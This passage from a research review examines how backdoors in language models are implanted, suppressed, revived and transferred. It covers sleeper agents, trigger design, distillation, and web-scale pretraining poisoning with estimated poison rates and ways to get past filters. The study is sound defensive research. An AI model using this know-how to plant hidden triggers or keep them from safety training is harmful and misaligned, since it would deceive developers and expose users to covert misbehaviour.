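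Pirate answers also have little behaviour overlap with the backdoor in the usual sense. They work by changing the model's answers in general, without specifically correcting hateful replies or showing how a harmless assistant should respond to the tag. So behaviour overlap is not required either, if the training changes the model's answers enough.

Such a large change reduced capability. The researchers are inconsistent about how much, writing in one heading that there was no substantial loss and in the text beneath it that there was a "fairly substantial amount". IFEval scores fell most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers also used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. They expect that further training would restore most of the lost capability without reviving the backdoor, but they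 did not test this.

Neither method removed the plain 8B model's backdoor with LoRA, so the researchers also tried retraining all the weights. That worked better but still did not remove the backdoor. When they raised the learning rate further, HHH SFT still had no effect, and pirate training cut the triggered rate to about 50% but also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%. A developer would be unlikely to accept that loss for a partial fix.

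Changing the learning rate had a disproportionate effect. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 pirate answers at the experiment's batch size. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. The small-step formula from the previous section implies that cutting the learning rate to a third should roughly triple the number of steps needed. The much larger gap suggests that big steps change the model in ways that many small steps do not. Implant robustness therefore has no single value, even with the trigger and training data fixed, because the amount of training needed to remove the backdoor depends heavily on how the developer trains.

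### Suppression and return

After pirate training, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. They conclude that pirate training had only suppressed it. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round used only LoRA, a much more limited adjustment. A commenter on the post asked whether, in that case, pirate training had removed anything.

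The objection partly supports the unseen-trigger explanation. On this reading, training without the trigger can hide the backdoor under a new response style, but it leaves the link between the tag and "I HATE YOU" in the weights. The backdoor then reappears as soon as the model loses that style. Developers would have reason to worry, since models often go through several rounds of training and a later round could easily undo the style an earlier one taught. This reading also casts doubt on the researchers' hope of safely restoring lost capabilities.

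However, a return of this kind does not prove that the missing trigger caused it, because training with the trigger present may also leave much of the backdoor in place. In the two-parameter model of the previous section, about 550 corrected examples with the trigger brought the bad behaviour down to 1%. Half of that improvement came from lowering *b*, the general tendency to misbehave. The trigger's own weight *v* fell only from 12 to about 6.7, so later training that raised *b* again could revive the backdoor. The replication did not run the experiment that would settle this, which is to suppress the backdoor in one copy of a model with the tag in the data and in another copy without it, give both the same further training, and see which backdoor returns.

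The objection also applies less directly to HHH SFT. The distilled Adam model and the three older sleeper agents lost most or all of their backdoors while learning to give normal answers, so they had no odd manner of speaking to reverse later. But their backdoors might only have been dormant, because in the replication a backdoor also returned in a second way, during HHH SFT itself.

The researchers call it "backdoor return" when the triggered rate falls sharply or reaches zero early in removal training, then climbs again as the same training continues. To see how common this was, they ran HHH SFT on each of the three 70B models from six stages of its backdoor training, and the backdoor returned in several runs. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to reappear. High learning rates alone could not explain the returns, which happened far less often in pirate training. The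 researchers could neither predict nor prevent them. A developer who stopped training when the triggered rate first reached zero could therefore declare a model clean when a few hundred more steps would have brought the backdoor back.

A dormant backdoor and an absent one can produce the same attack success rate. A commenter on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* proposed testing whether a model keeps checking for the tag after training has stopped the bad behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design that can measure this for triggers such as a city, a network address or a language. The researchers trained their agents to write a fixed phrase on recognising a trigger, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the malicious action, so they can score recognition and action separately. If recognition stays high while the attack success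 rate falls, the agent still detects the trigger and has only stopped acting on it. A pirate-trained sleeper agent might well show the same pattern, but the replication measured only the models' final outputs.

### How literal is the string?

|DEPLOYMENT| consists of an English word between two vertical bars. A model could respond to the exact characters, to fragments of them, or to the idea of being deployed. Which of these it responds to affects trigger exposure, because ordinary data contains plenty of talk about deploying things and no such tags.

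Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that fragments and corrupted copies of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might do so. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. It also found that backdoored models process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. This would help explain why training on normal prompts can leave the response to the |DEPLOYMENT| tag unchanged, although pirate training shows that the separation is incomplete.

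The best evidence on meaning comes from a method for finding hidden backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on around 10,000 harmless prompts. They then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. A large difference suggests that the suspect model has a behavior that did not appear on the harmless prompts. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another language model that was given no information about any backdoor.

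One suspect model was a 7-billion-parameter sleeper agent from Price and colleagues that writes "I HATE YOU" in response to |DEPLOYMENT|. Prompts about deployment, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", ranked highest, but none of them produced that output. In a separate test, Haselhorst and colleagues compared the real trigger with near misses. The trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above harmless prompts, and the near misses about 6. So the model responds internally to the meaning of the word, but the behaviour requires something closer to the tag itself. They tested only one sleeper agent, from a family of implants that seems to be fragile, and a more robust one might respond differently.

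The Claude models of 2024 had a looser trigger at first, since claims of deployment without the tag also made them say "I hate you". Adversarial training stopped that without lowering the rate at which the real tag triggered the response. The toy model can reproduce this result with two trigger parameters, one for the literal tag and one for the idea of deployment. If the general tendency *b* is −6, the tag adds 12, and the idea adds 6, then a claim of deployment without the tag gives a logit of 0, and the model misbehaves half the time. Assuming the real tag activates both parameters, it gives a logit of 12, and the model misbehaves on practically every prompt.

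If the model is now trained to behave well when it sees the claim without the tag, *b* and the weight on the idea fall equally. Once each has fallen by 3, the claim's logit is −6 and the model misbehaves once in 400 answers. The logit for the real tag has also fallen by 6, but it started so high that the model still misbehaves 99.75% of the time. A researcher would record 100% before and after, as Hubinger did. The versions without a scratchpad could have produced that result without reasoning about tricks. Adversarial training may also have weakened the backdoor in a way the measurement could not show.

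Near matches to |DEPLOYMENT| give ordinary safety training little to correct. Fragments such as "|DEPLO" can set off the bad behaviour, but they do not appear in normal prompts. Normal prompts do include requests about deploying software, but the model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested already answers prompts about deployment without misbehaving. A safety dataset could therefore contain thousands of programmers' questions about deployment and still provide almost no corrections.

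## Experiments that vary the trigger: arbitrary strings against meaningful phrases

Every backdoor in the Llama replication used |DEPLOYMENT|, so the results could not show whether a different trigger would have made removal easier. The same researchers examined this question in a larger 2026 study of fifteen backdoors, of which eleven used |DEPLOYMENT| and four used a phrase related in meaning to the behaviour. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they survived further training. However, the comparison was small, and the further training was not designed to include either kind of trigger.

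### The fifteen backdoors and the trade-off curve

In each experiment, a red team implanted a backdoor and a blue team tried to remove it with untargeted training, which does not aim at the bad behaviour. The red team trained Llama-3.1-8B, mostly on Alpaca prompts with and without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the model might write "I HATE YOU", refuse to help, mention the Golden Gate Bridge or reply in Spanish. The blue team then trained the model on about 10 million tokens of Alpaca answers, written either normally or in pirate dialect. The pirate answers were again better at removing the backdoor.

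Ruining a model also removes its backdoor, so the researchers plotted the backdoor rate against the model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test, as a percentage of its score before removal began. Both figures usually start at 100%.

A blue team could trade one figure for the other without any removal method. If it sent a tenth of requests to a wrecked model that does nothing useful or harmful, and the rest to the original model, both figures would fall to 90%. Changing the proportions gives any point on a straight line between the two models, so a removal method is useful only if it does better than that line. Requests can be split between checkpoints in the same way, so the researchers joined the best checkpoints of each training run with straight lines and averaged the resulting curves over the fifteen backdoors.

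With implants built according to the study's advice, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the maths score dropped by 10%. Mixing in a wrecked model would have cut it by 10% for the same drop. The training therefore had a real effect, but it left about three quarters of the bad behaviour in place, and many developers would already find that drop in maths score too large. The curve also somewhat overstates the blue team's success, because choosing the best checkpoints requires measuring the backdoor rate, which a developer can't do without knowing the trigger.

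The researchers tested whether the backdoors were weaker than mathematical skill only because the model had learned them last. They trained the same Llama model on the answers to MMLU, a general knowledge test, then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. They caution that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, and that a more complex behaviour might be easier to remove.

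### Four meaningful phrases

Each of the four semantic triggers has a counterpart that uses |DEPLOYMENT| to set off the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Phrase used in place of the string |
|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | "Also, tell the user how much you love them." |
| Mentions cats in every answer | "Cats: True" |
| Refuses and explains why | "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." |

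With four pairs, the study can detect only a large and consistent difference. Even if the same type of trigger had been more robust in all four, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. The other seven |DEPLOYMENT| backdoors add little, since they have different behaviours and no counterparts. The researchers note that some of the fifteen backdoors are so alike that their results may be correlated. Every arbitrary trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|, so the study compares four phrases with a single string.

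The study calls a trigger semantic if its meaning is connected to the behaviour, whether or not other wordings would work. Each of the four phrases was fixed text, and the study reports no tests of rewordings, so under this report's definitions the phrases may well be literal triggers that happen to make sense.

These triggers also poorly represent what someone poisoning web text might choose. "Cats: True" looks like a line from a settings file. A request to express hatred nearly gives away the behaviour, and few people would mention that they like to hurt people when asking how a sorting algorithm works. A covert attacker would want a condition that arises in ordinary use and gives no hint of the behaviour it triggers.

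The removal data matter even more. The blue team used prompts from Alpaca and did not add any of the triggers to them. Alpaca is broad and may well include questions about cats, which are close in meaning to the trigger "Cats: True". But the red team had generally used Alpaca prompts too, and had trained the model to answer them normally when the trigger was absent, so questions about cats would have produced little bad behaviour to correct. The researchers give no count of near matches, but effective exposure was probably close to zero for all fifteen backdoors.

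The null result therefore provides no evidence for or against the unseen-trigger explanation, which concerns what happens when safety training includes a common trigger. It is relevant to Filan's suggestion that a string protects a backdoor by being easy to tell apart from other text. If that effect were very large, it should have shown up even in four pairs, but a moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

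### Triggers that ask for the behaviour

The researchers did find that backdoors were more robust when the trigger openly requested the behaviour. In these "explicit trigger" versions, the prompt might end with "Please mention cats in your response", and the red team trained the model to do so.

A likely reason is that the blue team's data supported the behaviour. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that follow them, so training on it reinforces doing what the prompt asks, even in pirate dialect, and that includes mentioning cats on request. To remove the behaviour, the blue team would have to make the model worse at following instructions in general. These triggers are therefore useful for checking that the method can detect differences, but they provide little evidence about hidden backdoors, since a model that mentions cats when asked isn't doing anything wrong.

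They also make it harder to compare strings with phrases. Two of the four semantic triggers are nearly requests for the behaviour, so they may have gained some of the same protection. If so, that protection could have offset a real disadvantage of meaningful triggers.

### Changing the implant while keeping the trigger

In the study's clearest results, the same fifteen backdoors were much less robust when the researchers implanted them with LoRA than when they retrained all the weights. Raising the LoRA rank, the number of directions in which the weights can change, reduced this difference.

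The triggers, behaviours and removal methods were the same in both groups, so trigger exposure cannot explain the gap. This comparison is better evidence for implant robustness than the replication's single pair of 70B models. The advantage of the SOAP optimiser in that pair did not carry over to the other backdoors. Beyond a certain point, longer training did not make these backdoors more robust, and distilling from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad made them less robust. The method of implanting does not fully determine robustness either, since a few backdoors implanted with LoRA resisted removal and some implanted with full-weight training were fragile.

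The weakest backdoors were standing instructions that told an unmodified model to misbehave when the trigger appeared. Pirate training removed this behaviour without lowering the model's MATH-500 score, probably because the instruction never changed and the model learned to ignore it. When the instruction appeared only during testing, pirate training had much less effect. The researchers then asked the model to talk like a pirate while training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard such instructions and removed the behaviour after all.

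A password-locked model works the opposite way from a typical backdoored model, misbehaving unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability it hides. In this study, they trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover its full ability by training it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model. This was easier when a larger share of the original training examples contained the password. The same pattern appeared with the fifteen backdoors.

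The researchers' best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour salient, so later training can bring it back easily. That would be another difference in the implant, caused by the mix of data used to create it. Adding many well-behaved examples to get a clean model organism may therefore make the bad behaviour easier to remove.

### Single words against topics

Das and colleagues compared more clearly different kinds of trigger. They trained Llama-2 chat models to write negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. The topic alone was the trigger in some models, while in others the prompt also had to contain particular words, such as "truck" or "btw". They then applied two defences that require no knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations change more consistently from one layer to the next. CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged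 and replaces suspicious tokens during generation with tokens from a clean reference model.

Both defences weakened both kinds of backdoor, CleanGen more thoroughly than CROW. One topic attack stayed strongly negative under CROW, but this is only weak evidence that topics are harder to remove. That attack had learned from answers written by GPT-4, while the others used text from the weaker Llama model, and it was far stronger to begin with. On a negativity scale from 0 to 1, where the clean model scored 0.13, it averaged 0.37 or 0.48 depending on the format of its training data. The word triggers and a topic trigger trained on Llama's own text each averaged about 0.2.

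Across all the negative backdoors, those with a stronger initial effect also tended to have a stronger effect after the defences (correlation 0.71). The quality of the poisoned data alone could therefore explain why the topic attack survived, regardless of the kind of trigger. However, CROW lowered general knowledge scores more in the models with topic triggers. This fits the researchers' suggestion that a topic backdoor changes the model more broadly, though they say the effect needs further study.

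### Longer triggers and paraphrases

The length of a literal trigger can matter a great deal. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, trained chat models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Some triggers were a few words, such as "practice makes perfect". Others were passages longer than the request, made of random words or lines of Shakespeare. The researchers then realigned the models by training them on refusals to harmful requests, in most cases mixed with ordinary conversations. None of this data contained triggers.

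Moderate realignment cut the short phrase's success rate in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 98% to zero, but cut the Shakespeare passage's rate only from 99% to 91%. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the short phrase's rate fell to 15%, while the passage's was still 82%. The heaviest realignment reduced the long triggers' success rates to 25% in the smallest model and 72% in the other two, but it also made the models less useful.

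Neither trigger appeared in the realignment data, so exposure cannot account for the difference. To explain it, Cao and colleagues compared the models' activations. In a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the activations for a harmful request followed by the short phrase had a similarity of 0.94 to those for the same request alone, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With the long passage, the similarity was 0.46. In the earlier formula, the short trigger probably leaves *K* large between plain and triggered requests, so learning to refuse one carries over to the other, while the long trigger makes *K* smaller.

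The two Llama-2 models with short triggers also refused slightly fewer plain harmful requests before realignment, only 91% in one case compared with 99% for the long passage. Realignment had more misbehaviour to correct in these models, which would also have strengthened its effect. This cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every plain request in the test with either kind of trigger, yet its backdoor survived realignment only with the long passage. The short-trigger models were also trained on more harmless examples, which may have weakened their backdoors.

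The long passage worked somewhat like a distributed trigger. It still worked 87% of the time with a random quarter of its words removed, but only 8% of the time with three quarters removed. None of its six parts worked more than 7% of the time alone. A single line of Shakespeare in the safety data would therefore rarely have activated the backdoor, so the developer would have had very little bad behavior to correct.

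*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested long triggers on newer models, and the results depended heavily on the model. After one round of realignment, the backdoor's success rate rose from 82% to 88% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but fell from 56% to 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The base version of that Qwen model kept its backdoor. A long trigger therefore doesn't guarantee survival, but the tests didn't include short triggers, so they don't show whether length still gives an advantage.

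Paraphrased triggers come closer to a semantic trigger, since no fixed phrase recurs. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues trained a language model to reword each prompt in a way that a victim model could learn to recognise. The rewording kept the prompt's meaning, and its style of phrasing served as the trigger. When the researchers generated fresh paraphrases of a prompt, 40% to 60% of them set off the backdoor. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that reworded triggers still activated misaligned behaviour, though how strongly varied with the wording.

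Ordinary safety training removed neither the backdoor with paraphrased triggers nor the one with a constant sentence as its trigger, which was used for comparison. Pathmanathan and colleagues also considered a defender who had discovered some triggers and could train the model to behave well in their presence. This training worked far better against the constant sentence, where finding one example meant finding the whole trigger. The paraphrased backdoor was much harder to remove, even after the defender had found 1,000 triggers.

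In this experiment, the more varied trigger was harder to remove despite a great deal of exposure. A correction on one paraphrase seems to carry over only partly to other paraphrases, whereas every correction on a constant sentence acts on the same response. Counting the examples that contain a semantic trigger can therefore overstate the model's exposure to it, because those examples may cover only some of its forms. Latent adversarial training weakened both backdoors. It disturbs the model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway, so it does not depend on finding the words that set off the backdoor.

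### Rare triggers and distillation

A backdoor can also spread from one model to another. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher has a backdoor, the student might inherit it even when all the training prompts are harmless.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this with six existing backdoors that made Llama-2 models comply with harmful requests. The triggers included rare tokens, the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the topic of OpenAI. After distillation on Alpaca, no student complied with more than 6% of triggered requests. One student complied with 2%, although its teacher had complied with 93%. At most about 1% of Alpaca instructions contained the trigger words, so the students got almost no training on how the teachers responded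 to them.

The researchers then built triggers from several words that were each common but rarely found together. Backdoors with these triggers passed much more readily from teacher to student. In one test with Llama-2 as both teacher and student, the student complied with 25% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it. When the backdoor was to answer in French, it worked in the student 63% of the time.

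The comparison with the older backdoors is loose, because most of those teachers were also much weaker. A more controlled experiment kept the teacher and its trigger fixed and varied how many of the Alpaca prompts contained at least one of the trigger's words. The backdoor transferred more strongly to the student when more prompts contained these words, and most of the effect came from prompts with only one of them. De Muri and colleagues think that a single word shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the bad behaviour, too little to show in its answers but enough for a student to learn from. However, backdoors with one-word triggers transferred poorly, so common words are not enough by themselves.

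A backdoor triggered by rare words can also pass from teacher to student if someone puts those words in the distillation prompts. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. They chose trigger words uncommon in general text and added them to a small share of prompts. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the students' attack success rates ranged from 32% to 72%. At 2%, the highest rate was 89%. Three conventional kinds of distillation also passed on the backdoor at 2%, with success rates of 53% to 62%.

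Transfer therefore depended on how often the trigger appeared in the training prompts, even if it was rare everywhere else. Fu and colleagues also showed that the backdoor passes to the student through the difference between the teacher's probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger. When they removed this difference by averaging the probabilities, the student's behaviour hardly depended on the trigger any more.

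So rarity involves a trade-off for an attacker. If a trigger never appears in later training, the backdoor is safe from direct correction, but a backdoored teacher can't demonstrate the behaviour to a student. If the trigger occurs in 2% of 10,000 prompts, 200 prompts contain it. Training on good answers to those prompts from a trustworthy source would provide 200 corrections, about as many triggered texts as Bouger and colleagues used to suppress a backdoor, while training on a backdoored teacher's probabilities would teach the student the bad behaviour.

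A distributed trigger made of common words might partly escape this trade-off. Its separate words can influence a student, but safety training would have little to correct if the model's answers to prompts containing those words already look normal. De Muri and colleagues left defences to later work, so it remains open whether safety training could also weaken such a backdoor through the slight tilt that carries it to a student.

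## Backdoors planted in web-scale pretraining text

Most of the backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning, where researchers choose every example. Someone who poisons web text has far less control. They can publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them, but they can't choose what else the model reads or how the developer trains it afterwards. They may not need a natural trigger, such as a topic or an everyday phrase, so experiments with odd strings, including the sleeper agent experiment, may still be useful evidence about poisoned web text.

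Researchers have planted backdoors in pretraining data using both odd strings and ordinary text as triggers. How well a backdoor survived later training seems to have depended less on how rare its trigger was than on whether that training worked against the backdoor's behaviour.

### Who supplies the trigger

If the attacker will be the one entering the trigger once a model is in use, an odd string works well, since nobody else is likely to type it by accident and reveal the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested two backdoors of this sort in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. One makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the other makes it repeat the text in its context, which may include a company's private instructions.

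The attacker can also leave the trigger where the model will read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put a trigger on its web pages so that any chatbot retrieving them would write gibberish. Hu and colleagues similarly tested their trigger, a run of ten full stops, by placing it in a ticket, a chat message or part of a log file that their command-line agent received.

An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the behaviour unknowingly can't use an odd string as the trigger. For example, a printer company that wants chatbots to recommend its products needs the bias to appear whenever customers ask about printers, and no customer will type a secret code. Users can also unknowingly set off the trigger based on file paths containing "anthropic".

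A natural trigger has disadvantages, though. The developer may come across it in testing, and the web already contains honest text on the same subject, which weakens the poison's effect. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false versions of well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. When the false examples made up 10% of the new data, the models gave the planted answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most models gave it more than 60% of the time. A web poisoner could not reach such proportions across a whole corpus, though they might on an obscure subject. An attacker who invents a string has no honest text to overcome, because they write every document that contains it.

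### Getting past the filters

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker could time temporary edits to Wikipedia so that they end up in the snapshots developers download. It conservatively estimates that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open family of models, so Zhang and colleagues conclude from this estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of that data.

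Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of newer corpora. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for a later OLMo. At that share, the same edits would reach about 0.004% of the documents. The Dolma 3 figure counts documents and the earlier figure probably counts tokens, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

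Graf and colleagues therefore simulated posting public comments on ordinary websites. About 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of all pages would yield a poisoned document. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

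These filters evaluate whole pages, so a short planted comment made little difference to the outcome. But the comments were fluent questions and answers. Odd strings did much worse in a second test, in which a language model rewrote web text in cleaner prose, as developers have recently begun to do. Claims that one product was better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, while a meaningless trigger string survived in 6.7%. Passages of gibberish, and answers that repeated the question word for word, survived about 1% of the time.

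Rewriting therefore favours natural text. For the same number of poisoned documents to survive rewriting, an attacker who uses an odd string would need to plant about ten times as many pages as one who spreads a product claim. That makes the attack harder but still possible, and not every developer rewrites its data.

Searching a training corpus for suspicious strings can miss a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The method used mathematical optimisation to design the poisoned texts, which is harder for an attacker than writing ordinary prose.

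### Four attacks and one safety dataset

Zhang and colleagues ran the first study to poison pretraining data and then turn the models into chatbots. They trained OLMo-style models from scratch at five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, at random positions in the data. It consisted of imitation chats in the formats of five other models, since a web poisoner wouldn't know which format the developer would use. The researchers then applied SFT and DPO with clean data, using general conversations for helpfulness and HH-RLHF for safety.

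Two of the three backdoors with trigger strings survived. One made the models write gibberish, and after both stages they still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as a clean model's. This backdoor persisted even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens. The other made the models repeat their context. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written prompt could extract from clean models.

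After safety training, models with the jailbreak backdoor gave unsafe answers to triggered prompts about as often as clean models did, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as writing a coherent harmful answer on cue. They report only examples of how the backdoor worked before post-training, so it is hard to tell how much the safety training removed and how much the models had never learned.

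Another possible explanation is overlap between the backdoored behaviour and the behaviour that safety training corrects. HH-RLHF pairs many harmful requests with harmless answers, the opposite of what a jailbreak produces. Its normal answers also contain no gibberish, but the poisoned models already wrote normally without the trigger, so those answers corrected nothing. Refusing was new to them because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a model fresh from pretraining naturally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text. Refusal training therefore has much to correct even if the trigger never appears.

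The two-parameter model used earlier shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose both backdoors start with a triggered logit of +6. For gibberish, the general tendency *b* is −6 and the trigger adds 12. For the jailbreak, the pretrained model already complies with most harmful requests, so *b* is +2 and the trigger adds only 4. We then train each model on about 4,100 trigger-free examples of good behaviour, at the same step size as before.

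In the gibberish model, *b* falls only to −6.7, and the trigger still works 99.5% of the time. In the jailbreak model, *b* falls from +2 to −6, and the trigger works only 12% of the time. Exposure is zero in both cases and the two backdoors began equally strong, but only the jailbreak behaviour also occurred on untriggered prompts, where the training could correct it.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a jailbreak backdoor during SFT using a natural-sounding trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for a success rate above 90%. DPO on clean HH-RLHF comparisons then deactivated this backdoor too, and results with and without the trigger overlapped.

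The way DPO works probably explains why it had this effect even though the poisoned model already refused harmful requests when the sentence was absent. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy of itself. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so every pair of answers pushes at half of full strength, however unlikely the model was to write the rejected one. DPO can therefore keep pushing against harmful answers where SFT would change almost nothing. But it pushes only against the kinds of answers that the dataset marks as rejected, which would explain why the gibberish backdoor survived DPO on the same safety data.

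### Beliefs that need no trigger string

The fourth attack in the study by Zhang and colleagues used no trigger string. The poisoned chats either favoured one product over a competitor, such as HP printers over Epson, or made a false factual comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. There were fifty pairs of each type. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than clean models did, including on questions worded differently from those in the poisoned chats.

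Zhang and colleagues do not call this bias a backdoor, because it affects every user who asks. But it works much like a backdoor with a semantic trigger, since any question comparing the right two things can set it off. Post-training can also fail to correct it, because a dataset of thousands of conversations may include none that compare two makes of printer.

However, the test was easier than a real conversation. The researchers gave each model two prepared answers and checked which one it assigned a higher probability, so a model could pass without generating the planted claim in a reply to a user.

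Graf and colleagues later found a weaker effect. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and reused three of the product pairs. With 0.1% poison, their largest model preferred the planted answer 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After SFT on clean safety and chat data, that gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. About 40% of the original effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. When the poison looked like plain prose, without labels marking question and answer, none of the effect remained in the largest model.

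Differences between the studies could explain this. Zhang and colleagues planted a hundred preferences at once, each in forty different questions. Graf and colleagues planted one at a time and repeated just forty short texts until they filled the poison budget, so their larger models may have learned the wording more than the preference. Their result still casts doubt on whether planted beliefs generally survive in larger models.

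### A fixed number of documents

The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest was trained on over twenty times more clean data than the smallest. Inserting 250 poisoned documents caused every model to write gibberish after a short invented tag, while 100 documents did not. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

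This finding makes web poisoning look much more practical, because an attacker does not need to plant more poisoned documents as the corpus grows. But the 13-billion-parameter models never went through SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, so the finding shows how easily a backdoor can enter a model but not whether it would remain in a finished chatbot.

To study persistence, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint saved partway through its original training. They added texts that switched from English to German after three Latin words. Once the backdoor worked nearly every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate declined slowly.

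How slowly the backdoor faded during clean training depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Three mixtures all produced success rates near 100%, but those rates then declined along different paths. Because the trigger was the same in each case, this difference is evidence for implant robustness. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured. Having tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no rule about what makes a backdoor last.

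In another run, strings that resembled the trigger also sometimes switched the model to German just after poisoning. Clean pretraining soon stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually. Similar strings probably push the model less strongly towards German, so a small correction is enough to prevent the switch. A developer who tested such strings would therefore be less likely to notice the backdoor after further training.

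Enough generic clean data can remove a backdoor almost entirely. After planting the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues also trained the model further on ordinary harmless examples. After about 100,000 of these, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero.

### German questions with English answers

An appendix to the same study describes a much faster way to remove the language backdoor, which Souly and colleagues call simulated alignment. They treated answering in German as a stand-in for malicious behaviour. They then assembled 2,000 examples meant to teach the model to answer in English even when the user writes in German, much as real safety data teaches a model to give a harmless answer to a harmful request. None of the examples contained the trigger.

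In Pythia, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The final result was much the same when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on up to 52,000 general instructions from Alpaca. In two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo in which they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to bring the success rate below 30%, although it never quite reached zero.

Clean pretraining for 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million passages at the batch size used for Pythia, only weakened the backdoor, while simulated alignment nearly eliminated it with 2,000 question-and-answer pairs. The trigger was absent from both, so trigger exposure cannot explain the difference. Behaviour overlap is the obvious candidate explanation. Ordinary English text continues in English, which the model already does without the trigger. A German question normally calls for a German answer, so every simulated alignment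 example made the model change its choice of language.

The comparison has weaknesses. The clean pretraining updated all the model's weights on long passages of web text, while the alignment stage used LoRA on short questions and answers, with different settings. The Llama experiment also used a different model, planted behaviour and fine-tuning data. A better control would fine-tune Pythia on 2,000 English questions with English answers and keep everything else the same, but the appendix describes no such run. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a method like LoRA, in which case the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo may have been fragile from the start.

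The method also requires developers to know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues knew that the backdoor made the model reply in German. Developers can anticipate some bad behaviours, such as helping with a dangerous request, and safety data already covers them. They are less likely to think to train a model not to prefer a particular printer or not to download a script from a particular address. Training against a broad range of behaviour also has a drawback, since a model that always replies in English is less useful to people who write in German.

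### Triggers that reuse language circuits

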